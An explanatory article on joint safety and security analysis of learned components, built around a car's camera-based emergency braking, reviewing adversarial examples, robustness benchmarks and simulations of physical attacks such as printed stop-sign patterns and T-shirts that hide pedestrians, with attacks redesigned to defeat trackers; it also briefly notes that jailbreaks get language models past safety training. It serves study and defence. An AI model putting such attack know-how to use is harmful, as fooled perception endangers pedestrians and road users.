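# Combining safety and security analysis for systems with learned components

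## What do safety analysis and security analysis each look for?

In safety analysis, engineers look for ways a system can accidentally hurt people or damage its surroundings, while in security analysis they look for ways someone can deliberately attack it. In most industries, different people do the two analyses, using different methods. That division becomes awkward once a system contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, a camera-based pedestrian detector can miss a person because the sun is low or because someone has printed a pattern that disrupts detection, and the person is in the same danger either way.

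A car with automatic emergency braking makes the problem concrete. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights that training has adjusted. The network marks any pedestrian it detects. A radar measures the distance and speed of objects ahead. When the network reports a pedestrian in the car's path and the radar confirms an object at the same spot, a control program applies the brakes. Two things can go badly wrong:

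- **H1:** the car does not brake although a pedestrian is in its path.
- **H2:** the car brakes hard without cause.

H2 can kill the people in the car if a lorry is close behind, even though it sounds milder than H1. The radar check makes H2 rarer, because one mistaken sensor can no longer trigger the brakes on its own. It also adds another way for H1 to happen, because either sensor can now prevent braking by missing the pedestrian.

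### Fault, failure, hazard, threat, vulnerability, risk

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a chain of terms for tracing an accident back to its origin. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause to which people attribute the error. In the car, a cracked mount tilts the camera (fault), the network places the pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road (error), and the brakes stay off (failure). Many errors never cause a failure. If the network misses a person in one image and finds her in the next, the car may still brake in time. Faults can also lie dormant. For example, the lack of wheelchair users in a training set has no effect until the car meets one.

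Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines a hazard in a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020) as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. H1 is a hazard, and the collision is the loss. H1 may not end in a collision, because the pedestrian may jump clear or the driver may brake, but the designers control neither. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, gives the example of air traffic control, where the hazard is two aircraft closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Whether they then collide depends partly on the pilots' alertness, which the control system cannot guarantee.

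Hazards can arise without any breakdown. As Rushby points out, a perfectly reliable system is unsafe if its required service is wrong. If the braking system's requirements mention only people who walk upright, a car can meet them and still hit a crawling child. Avižienis and colleagues would still call this a failure, because they include cases where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Automotive engineers call a limit that causes unsafe behaviour when nothing has broken a functional insufficiency. The circumstance that exposes the limit, such as low sun or a crawling child, is a triggering condition.

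Security engineers start from threats and vulnerabilities. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), under which authorities approve vehicles for cyber security, defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual. A vulnerability is a weakness that one or more threats can exploit. Someone who prints a pattern to stop the car from braking poses a threat, and the network's sensitivity to that pattern is the vulnerability. The regulation's definition of a threat does not require intent, so read literally it would include fog. Security engineers usually use "threat" more narrowly to mean a way in which a deliberate actor could compromise the system.

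"Risk" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because the two professions define it differently. In safety, it combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Notion of Security Risk*, which discusses a draft guide on cyber security in international standards, argues that this definition is misplaced in security because the notion of probability is misplaced there. UNECE's regulation defines risk without mentioning probability, as the potential that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and so cause harm. In the car example, engineers can use test drives to estimate how often the detector misses people at dusk, but not how many people will wear the printed pattern next year. Car makers run separate procedures for the two kinds of risk, HARA for hazards and TARA for attacks, and the resulting ratings are not on the same scale.

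### Why nobody can check a learned component line by line

The car's control program contains a rule that an engineer can read and compare with the written requirement: apply the brakes if there is a pedestrian report, a matching radar echo and a short enough distance. She cannot check the network this way, because none of its weights corresponds to a requirement. Writing a formal requirement for the network is also difficult. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that engineers do not know how to state formally what it means for an image to contain a car, and a pedestrian is no easier to define.

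In practice, the training data serve as the specification. The developers collect images, people draw a box around each pedestrian, and training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the boxes. The National Academies observe that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera images and readings from the other sensors. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. This assumption is hard to guarantee for some learning methods.

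A network trained on data can make errors even when no part is broken and no one intends harm. The data may have gaps, and training favours common situations at the expense of rare ones. Annotators sometimes omit or misplace the box around an object. The network may also learn a coincidence in the data, like a classifier in the National Academies' report that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. After the car has left the factory, conditions on the road can come to differ from those in the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Current methods can prove that a network withstands certain small changes to an image, but they cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks, so developers rely on testing.

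An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a learned component err. Early examples slightly changed the pixels of a digital image, which requires access to the image file. Physical versions matter more for a car, and researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar modifications. Such inputs have proved hard to defend against. The National Academies report that the best systems on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for resistance to adversarial inputs, had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy under attack.

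### Where the two disciplines differ, and where the difference blurs

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the disciplines by what they protect, whom or what they protect it from, and how they reason about likelihood. The paper is mainly about large language models, but the comparison also applies to the car.

Safety work, on their account, tries to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security work protects the system itself from hostile outsiders. In practice, a security engineer tries to ensure that nobody can tamper with the training data, manipulate the model's input or extract private records. She would record a defect if an outsider could make the detector miss a person, even if only in a laboratory. A safety engineer would ask whether the car then fails to brake. Some security losses correspond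 to neither H1 nor H2. For example, a thief who copies the street footage from the training set harms the people in it but does not affect the car's braking.

Qi and colleagues defend the bench-level view by arguing that a language model's refusal mechanism is worth protecting in itself, because later models will be more capable and the same weakness will do more harm. They are responding to critics who say that jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its refusals, pose no practical hazard because the bomb-making advice they produce is naive. Similar reasoning applies to the car. If the radar makes up for most of the detector's mistakes today, an attack on the detector may seem to have little practical importance, but the same attack could be dangerous in a cheaper version of the car without radar.

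Most people distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. But a camera can't detect the intent behind what it records. A life-size photograph of a man might be on a bus shelter, in the hands of a teenager who wants to see whether cars stop, or in the hands of someone who wants a crash. The network receives much the same pixels in each case, and if the radar happens to return an echo from that spot, H2 can follow. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this grey area, mentioning casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement and citing the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

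Their remaining contrast, which has the largest practical consequences, is about likelihood. Safety engineers can often assume that accidents come from a fairly stable distribution of situations and try to reduce the average loss. Security engineers face an opponent who looks for the worst case and adapts to each defence. Qi and colleagues write that an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to a failure may exploit it every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million times. Suppose the detector fails when a pedestrian wears a particular coat, at a particular angle, in evening light, and this combination occurs in one in a million encounters with pedestrians. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would meet it about once in ten days, but someone who has worked out the combination can produce it every evening. Researchers judge defences harshly for the same reason.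 A single successful attack can discredit a defence, whereas a safety measure is worthwhile if it prevents nine accidents in ten.

The assumption of a stable distribution is somewhat idealised, though, especially for learned components, because the mix of situations they encounter can shift. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, add that historical data often fail safety engineers too, because accidents can come from an unexpected build-up of circumstances and because a new design has no history. Security analysis still differs in having to account for adaptation, since attackers change their methods after the manufacturer improves the detector, whereas fog does not change in response.

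Harm to the system can also lead to harm by the system, so the distinction between them is not sharp. If a person wearing the printed pattern steps in front of the car, the pattern compromises the integrity of the network's output, which is a security failure. The control program then receives no pedestrian report and leaves the brakes off, which is H1. The resulting injury is a safety matter. Qi and colleagues describe this chain in general terms and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety.

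Leveson goes further in her chapter in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's volume, defining safety as freedom from losses, whatever their cause, which makes security part of safety. An operator may wrongly believe that a valve is closed because a sensor has failed or because an intruder has falsified the reading. In her view, intent only adds some causal scenarios to the analysis, and the best countermeasure is often the same. Her example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that made Iranian centrifuges spin too fast. A mechanical limiter would have held the speed down whether the wrong command came from a mistake or from sabotage.

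This argument is persuasive for hazards, since H1 and H2 are the same whether an accident or an attacker causes them. It is less persuasive for countermeasures. A limiter restricts excessive actions, so it might help with H2, for instance by capping how hard the car can brake at motorway speed. But it can't help with H1, where the car fails to act because no pedestrian was reported. Preventing H1 depends on detection, and a detector that copes with accidents may do badly against an attacker. Qi and colleagues find the same pattern in language models, where safety training reduces accidental harm but jailbreaks still circumvent it easily. Whether the safety and security professions should merge their analyses, as Leveson's definition suggests, remains in dispute.

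### Why the disciplines grew apart

Safety and security analysis are separate for historical reasons more than logical ones. Safety engineering developed around hazardous technology such as chemical plants, aircraft and power stations, where engineers learned something from each accident about preventing the next. Paul (2015) states in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that the field traditionally left out malevolent behaviour. According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, security had strong ties to the defence of the state until the end of the Cold War, and civilian industry was much less concerned with it than with accidents until the attacks of 11 September 2001.

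Computer security began with a concern for secrecy. Rushby describes an influential model by Bell and La Padula, in which a program may read data only at or below its own level of classification and write data only at or above it. These rules stop secrets from leaking to lower levels, but they don't address hazards such as a car failing to brake. By 2004, Avižienis and colleagues described dependability and security as following "distinct, but convergent paths". Dependability researchers had realised that non-malicious faults were only part of the problem, and security researchers had realised that they had neglected integrity and availability in favour of confidentiality. *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2013) reviews techniques that one field had borrowed from the other, with 201 references.

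Habits and institutions have still kept safety and security analysis apart. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point to differences in technique, risk assessment and culture. Safety researchers publish as openly as they can, while security research may require confidentiality. Qi and colleagues recount that in nuclear cooperation, the United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, because sharing security technology could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Research funding has been divided in the same way. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such work under its own programme.

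A safety process also does not automatically cover security. American medical device makers already had to manage risk under quality rules, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure that they considered cyber security, and in 2022 Congress made it a legal requirement.

### When accident and attack arrive through the same lens

In a conventional braking system, safety and security work could be divided on a physical basis. Accidental failures came mostly from worn parts, bad wiring and programming mistakes, while an attacker had to reach the electronics, for example through a diagnostic socket or a radio link. Separate teams could therefore check the components and secure the access points.

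The camera and its network remove that basis. Low sun and a printed pattern both reach the network as pixels, and the car cannot block this input because it has to see the road. The attacker needs no password and never touches the vehicle. The sun and the pattern may lead to the same output, an image with no pedestrian marked, so an investigator cannot tell an accident from an attack by the output alone. It is also unclear whether current rules cover such an attack, because UNECE defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a pattern printed on a coat may not count as a cyber threat.

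Restricting where the car may use the function helps less than it used to. Manufacturers limit accidental causes by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 60 km/h. These limits exclude night and heavy rain, but they don't stop an attacker from wearing the printed pattern on a clear, dry afternoon.

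Safety and security teams also learn different things from the same test results. If the manufacturer drives for a year within the design domain and records few missed pedestrians, the safety team has good evidence about how well the cars detect the kinds of pedestrians they encountered, but the security team has learned very little about what failures an attacker could find by searching for them. Testing the network on deliberately altered images would likewise provide little evidence about how it handles glare. An engineer estimating the likelihood of H1 therefore needs both kinds of evidence about the network and must keep them distinct, even where both point to the same weakness.

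## Do accidental errors and adversarial inputs come from the same weakness?

If the detector's accidental and adversarial misses had the same cause, the safety and security teams could share much of their testing, and one fix would help both. Most experiments on this question use image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, because they are simpler to test than pedestrian detectors. In these experiments, errors caused by random noise are closely related to adversarial errors. The relation is much weaker for errors caused by fog, low contrast or changes in what the images contain, and a network that resists attacks better sometimes performs worse in bad weather.

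### Average risk and adversarial risk

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f(x) the network's output. A loss function L gives a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Average risk is the expected loss over natural inputs, meaning images drawn at random from those the camera would normally record:

average risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

For adversarial risk, an attacker may add a change δ to each image, up to a limit ε, and picks the change that causes the largest loss:

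adversarial risk = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum taken over every δ no larger than ε

Two common measures of the size of δ are the largest change to any single pixel value and the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes adversarial training, a widely used defence, as choosing the network's weights to make adversarial risk small. At each step, the training program searches for a damaging change to each image, then adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right answer.

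If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are shares of images. Suppose engineers test the detector on 10,000 images that each show a pedestrian, and it misses the pedestrian in 100. Its average risk is 1 percent. For 4,000 of the other 9,900 images, a search finds a change within the limit that makes the detector miss. The adversarial risk is then at least 41 percent, because the search may have overlooked changes that would cause misses in more images.

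Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe accidental errors and adversarial inputs using the error set, which contains every possible input that the classifier gets wrong. An accidental error occurs when a natural image falls in this set. An attacker starts from an ordinary image and searches for a nearby image in the set. Average risk therefore depends on how much of the natural distribution the error set covers, and adversarial risk depends on how close the set is to ordinary images. Over the same images, adversarial risk can't be lower than average risk, since the attacker can leave an image unchanged, but the definitions don't limit how much higher it can be.

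### From errors in noise to errors nearby

For Gaussian noise, engineers can use the error rate to estimate the distance from an image to the nearest error. They start with an image that the network classifies correctly and make noisy copies by adding to each pixel value an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The network gets a share p of these copies wrong. The estimate assumes that the decision boundary, the surface between right and wrong answers, is flat and lies at distance d from the clean image.

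Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are, and the network errs when it exceeds d. Setting the probability of this equal to p gives

d = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − p) is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability p.

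If pixel values run from 0 to 1, s = 0.1 and p = 1 percent, the quantile is about 2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so the noise has a typical length of s times the square root of 150,528, or about 38.8. Random noise of that length causes an error once in a hundred tries, but an attacker who knows the right direction can cause one with a change about 167 times shorter. Spread evenly over the image, that change would shift each value by less than a fifth of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

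The gap between the length of the noise and the distance to the nearest error widens with image resolution. Ford and colleagues use the same example for images with only 3,072 values, where the noise has a length of about 5.54 and the nearest error is a little over 20 times closer. Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from one noisy copy in a hundred to one in a million, would move the nearest error only from 0.23 to about 0.48, so an attacker would have to make a change about twice as large.

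The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly nudging the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

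The formula's prediction can still be far off for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, based on the noisy copies that the network labelled as a miniature poodle. A search aimed at a particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An engineer can use the formula to understand why small attacks are likely to exist, but not to set a safe minimum distance.

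The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary, but it limits the distance to an error only for noisy copies of an image, not for the clean image itself. Among all error sets that the noise hits with a given probability p below one half, a set with a flat boundary keeps the median noisy copy farthest from an error. So for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within s × Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error.

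Noisy copies of an image can lie close to errors even when the clean image does not. A hypothetical classifier might err exactly when an image is more than 38.96 away from the clean one. In the example above, it would fail on about 1 percent of noisy copies, and half of the copies would lie within about 0.16 of an error, yet no small change to the clean image would fool it. The experiments by Ford and colleagues suggest that real networks behave differently, but that finding comes from the networks they tested and does not follow from the theorem. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound relating the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error, but for a simple synthetic dataset. Such proofs need an exact description of the data, which nobody has for street scenes.

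Engineers can turn good performance in noise into a guarantee by changing how the system decides. In randomised smoothing, which Yan and Yin also describe, the system adds noise to many copies of an image and outputs the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the network gives the top label with probability at least a and any other label with probability at most b. Then no change to the image shorter than (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)) can alter the output. With s = 0.1, a = 99 percent and b = 1 percent, this guaranteed radius is 0.23, which is also the distance at which an attack on the flat-boundary network first succeeds.

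However, the guarantee holds only for the vote, not for a single run of the network, and it covers only very small changes. A printed pattern that alters 1,000 pixels of a coat by 0.3 in each colour has a length of about 16, which is too large for the guarantee to cover.

### Does training against attacks reduce accidental errors?

If both kinds of error belong to one set, training that moves the set away from ordinary images should reduce both. Ford and colleagues tested this with three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained on images with random noise. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark with 15 artificial corruptions, each at five strengths.

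| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise (graininess) | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog, strongest level | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |

The prediction holds for noise, but the results for blur are mixed. Adversarial training and training on noise both help greatly with glass blur. Adversarial training slightly lowers accuracy under defocus and motion blur, and training on noise lowers it under every type of blur except glass. The prediction fails badly for fog and low contrast. A safety team that looked only at the average in the top row would approve adversarial training as an improvement of more than four points, although it raises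 the error rate in the thickest fog from about 23 to 56 percent. Ford and colleagues leave the cause open. A plausible explanation is that fog pulls all pixel values towards the same grey, which shrinks the difference between a figure and its background to the size of the changes that training has made the network ignore.

The same paper contains a stronger exception on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network resisted small changes but did worse than an ordinary network in several kinds of noise. With "pepper" noise, its accuracy was 27.5 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each grey value into black or white, which removes small changes to the pixels but offers no protection against larger ones.

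Adversarial training also tends to raise average risk on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench and compared nearly all of them with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The mean loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four groups of models. The mean loss was 8.5 points for the 30 ImageNet classifiers, where Bunzel matched every design directly. Only two of the adversarially trained classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel compared published accuracies and did not retrain the networks, so differences in training recipe may explain part of the gap. The car maker has to weigh the protection against that loss.

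An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), covers 55 ImageNet models and reports an inherent trade-off between resistance to attack and natural robustness within any one network design. Pre-training on more data improved natural robustness.

Newer results suggest that the size of the conflict depends partly on how the network is trained. *Generalist++* (2025) compares pure adversarial training with a mixture of adversarial and ordinary training. With the larger of two networks, the mixture raised accuracy on the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions by about 1.5 points, and on a harder version with 100 classes by more than 4 points. With the smaller network, the gain was about one point at most. These gains are modest, and they do not show that the mixture matches ordinary training in fog.

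Training a network to withstand one accidental corruption may not protect it against another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that further training a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on blurred images barely changed its accuracy on noisy ones, and that training on noisy images barely changed accuracy on blurred ones. The blur was Gaussian, and the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues had also gained nothing on that kind of blur, with 74.2 percent accuracy against 75.3 percent for ordinary training. The newer paper calls its networks "adversarially trained" although it used random corruptions and did not search for the worst case, so a security engineer who relied on the label would credit them with protection that nobody had tested.

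### What happens with object detectors

A detector has to find each object as well as name it, so results from classifiers may not carry over. The largest direct comparison is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 object detectors. The researchers gave each detector two scores, its worst performance under a set of attacks and its worst under a set of artificial corruptions that included snow, fog, low light and motion blur.

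Detectors that did well on ordinary images also did relatively well on corrupted ones, but the researchers found no correlation between resistance to attack and resistance to corruption. This is only weak evidence for two separate weaknesses, because nearly all the detectors failed almost completely on a few corruptions, including a realistic simulation of fog and two kinds of motion blur. When every detector scores close to zero, a real correlation can disappear, and the researchers warn that the low scores hardly permit a conclusion. They also used general-purpose attacks, and attacks designed for detectors might have produced a different ranking.

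The same study found a positive but not strong correlation between the two kinds of resistance across 76 networks for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. The correlation appeared only for attacks with a limit on the total size of the change to the image. Attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value defeated almost every network, which again left little to compare.

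Researchers in such studies usually report average precision, which is also a poor estimate of H1, the hazard that the car does not brake for a pedestrian. Average precision combines results over many confidence thresholds, but a car uses one threshold to decide what counts as a pedestrian. As *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, average precision does not directly give the miss rate at that threshold. Real test images are also scarce. The Foggy Driving dataset, for example, has 101. If a detector passed on all 101, and the images were independent samples of foggy streets, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

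### When the contents of the images change

Unlike fog, which changes how a scene looks, some shifts change what is in it, and the network may fail on these because it has learned the wrong clue. Suppose that 95 percent of the training images show either both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing or neither. The network can then rely partly on the crossing and partly on the person's shape.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a simplified classifier with two such features. Each feature forms two bell-shaped clusters, and its separability measures how far apart they are relative to their spread. If both features have a separability of 4, giving the crossing 0.3 times the weight of the shape is close to the best choice for this training mix. With these values, the paper's formula gives an error rate of about 0.6 percent where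 the two features agree and 9 percent where they conflict, but the average over the training mix is only 1.1 percent. Average risk is therefore a poor guide to errors on pedestrians away from crossings, even without an attack.

Earlier work had concluded that adversarial training makes networks rely more on misleading clues. Wang and colleagues find that the effect depends on the data, and that it is harmful when the misleading clue is easier to separate than the real one. If the misleading clue correlates only moderately with the label, or if the real clue is easier to separate, training on attacks that limit the change to each input value can reduce reliance on the misleading clue. This result may explain why studies disagree, but Wang and colleagues checked it on synthetic data, so a car maker still has to find out which case applies to its own street images.

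Training on attacks seems to transfer better when the attacks resemble something that happens on the road. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) generated realistic damage to traffic signs that would fool a sign classifier, then trained a classifier on the damaged signs. This classifier recognised signs with real damage better than one trained on standard corruptions such as blur and noise. The search for attacks, a security task, produced training data that was useful for safety because rust and vandalism leave similar marks.

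Broader training data can also help, but unevenly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four versions of CLIP, a widely used image model, that differ in their training data. At medium strength, artificial corruptions caused failures on 13.2 to 25.8 percent of images, depending on the version. For artistic renderings of objects, the range was much narrower, at 6.3 to 9.5 percent. The researchers conclude that selecting data carefully matters more than volume.

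Results at one strength do not predict results at another, either. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that increases a shift gradually, one network beat the others on images with a slight painting style but did worse than them when the style was strong. Failures accumulated slowly as snow increased, whereas with a cartoon style many appeared at about the same strength. An engineer who tests detectors only in light snow therefore can't assume that the best one will also be the best in heavy snow.

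An attacker can also choose to attack on a foggy day. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether protection against attacks holds when images differ from the training data, using 23 such shifts and six types of attack that the networks had not met in training. In the published version, Li et al. (2024) conclude that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under such shifts. Testing the braking system's camera in good weather, even against a skilled attacker, may therefore overstate its protection in bad weather.

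### Which evidence can serve both analyses

Individual failures are the easiest evidence for the safety and security teams to share. An image that makes the detector miss a pedestrian belongs to the error set whether a test driver recorded it or a search program produced it. If the security team finds that slightly darkening a coat causes a miss, the safety team can check how often the detector misses pedestrians in dark coats at dusk. The security team should also know about natural misses, because they give an attacker a promising place to start.

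Both teams can use tests with random noise as a warning. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random image resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test takes little compute and would have raised doubts about these defences early. But it does not settle whether a defence improves safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which a defence that attackers had bypassed still gave substantial protection against common corruptions. Such a defence may still be worth having in the car as a safety measure.

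Both teams also need to test the network on the images it will actually receive. Ford and colleagues tested one ImageNet network on strong Gaussian noise and measured 57 percent accuracy when they added the noise in memory. Accuracy was only 10 percent on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images with JPEG compression. The compression was not an attack, and people can hardly see the difference it makes. For the braking system, a change in how the camera compresses its images could invalidate both teams' results.

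A low error rate on natural inputs cannot show that a system is secure, because it puts no upper limit on adversarial risk, however much test driving the rate is based on.

An attack experiment gives only a lower estimate of adversarial risk, since a better search might find more errors. A proof that no change within ε makes the detector miss more than 2 percent of pedestrians would also show that it misses at most 2 percent of unaltered ones in the same population. But even that proof would not cover thick fog or the printed pattern. A common limit for ε on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel value, or about 0.03. Fog that mixes a dark coat, with a pixel value of 0.1, half and half with white raises the value to 0.55, a change about 14 times larger than the limit.

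Unusual clothing also lies outside the limit, and none of the corruptions in DetecBench changes what people wear. To learn whether the detector recognises someone in a long cape, the safety team needs images of people in capes, and the security team needs to search for the cape that most impairs detection. The radar and the rest of the vehicle determine whether the car would still brake after a missed detection.

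## When does a fooled model endanger the whole system?

A fooled detector endangers people when its error lasts through the second or two in which the car has to start braking and nothing else in the car compensates for it. Many errors are too brief or come too early to matter. In simulations and in tests on production cars, attacks that had fooled a detector about half the time often left the car's behaviour unchanged. Other experiments ended in collisions or abrupt stops, and modest differences in speed, braking strength or sensors could change the outcome.

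### How a car absorbs missed detections

Suppose the car with automatic emergency braking travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its camera takes 20 images per second. The network can first detect a pedestrian at 40 metres. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop. The camera therefore takes about 37 images between the first possible detection and the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision.

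Driving systems rarely act on a single image. A tracker, which links detections from one image to the next, first has to find the same object in several images in a row. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) use settings from Baidu's driving system Apollo that require four. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of images, at random, the chance that it never detects the pedestrian four times in a row is less than one in a million. That chance rises to about 28 percent if it misses the pedestrian in 50 percent of images, and to over 99 percent if it misses the pedestrian in 90 percent.

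This calculation unrealistically treats each image as independent. A pattern that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next, because the angle and light have hardly changed. When misses cluster like this, a detector with a low overall miss rate can still miss someone throughout an approach.

The tracker also keeps following a confirmed object through gaps in detection. With the Apollo settings, it drops the object only after six images in a row without a detection. With settings from a research paper, it does so only after 40, or two seconds at 20 images per second. Even an attack that prevents detection in 98 percent of images would have only a 45 percent chance of preventing it throughout a given stretch of 40 images.

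A short gap in detection does more harm if the car treats the object as new when it reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. In highway runs, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception system for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller then treated it as newly detected and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average, a delay in which a car at 100 km/h covers about 17 metres. A collision occurred in 27.3 percent of the runs.

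An attack success rate is usually the share of images in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. The rate of hazardous events is the share of approaches in which the car fails to brake (H1) or brakes hard without cause (H2). Researchers have mostly measured attack success. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for automated driving and found that only about a quarter of the work tested the whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4 percent did. In comparable reviews, the share with whole-system tests was 100 percent for attacks on drones and 94 percent for attacks on speech recognition. Cost explains part of the difference. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for one research vehicle.

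### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested whether three published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car run the sign. The attacker must know the detector in detail to design a pattern, which is then printed and fixed to the sign. They filmed the printed signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each of four detectors found them at each distance. They then fed detections at those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner that chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller. They ran each case ten times at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph.

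On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45 percent of images. But the car never ran an attacked sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for an ordinary one.

The attacks worked, but not at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the car had to begin braking about 15 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4 percent of images, so the tracker did not lose it.

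A high attack success rate can be misleading. The highest rate, 71.2 percent, is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector it targeted never found an ordinary sign either. Scored the same way, that detector missed the ordinary sign in about 66 percent of images, so the printed pattern accounted for only about five of the 71 percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

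Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car decides whether to brake. This raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average. The tracker had compensated for the earlier attacks because their designers hadn't accounted for it, so the first result is weak evidence that the car is safe from an attacker who knows how it works.

The attack's success also depended on the car's tracker and braking settings. The researchers tested one attack at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. When the car could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, the original attack never caused a violation. With braking limited to 3.4, it caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. A car with stronger brakes can start braking closer to the sign, where the detector is more reliable.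 Averaged over all six combinations, the original attack succeeded in 18 percent of runs and the redesigned one in about 98 percent.

The same researchers simulated a pedestrian wearing a printed T-shirt that hides her from the detector, an attack that leads directly to H1. They tested three detectors, with ten runs for each detector at each speed.

| Speed | Collisions, original T-shirt | Collisions, redesigned T-shirt |
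|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| 30 mph | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| 35 mph | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

With the original T-shirt and the same detectors, increasing the speed by 10 mph raised the number of collisions from 2 to 24. A speed limit in the operational design domain can therefore reduce the danger from some attacks as well as from accidents.

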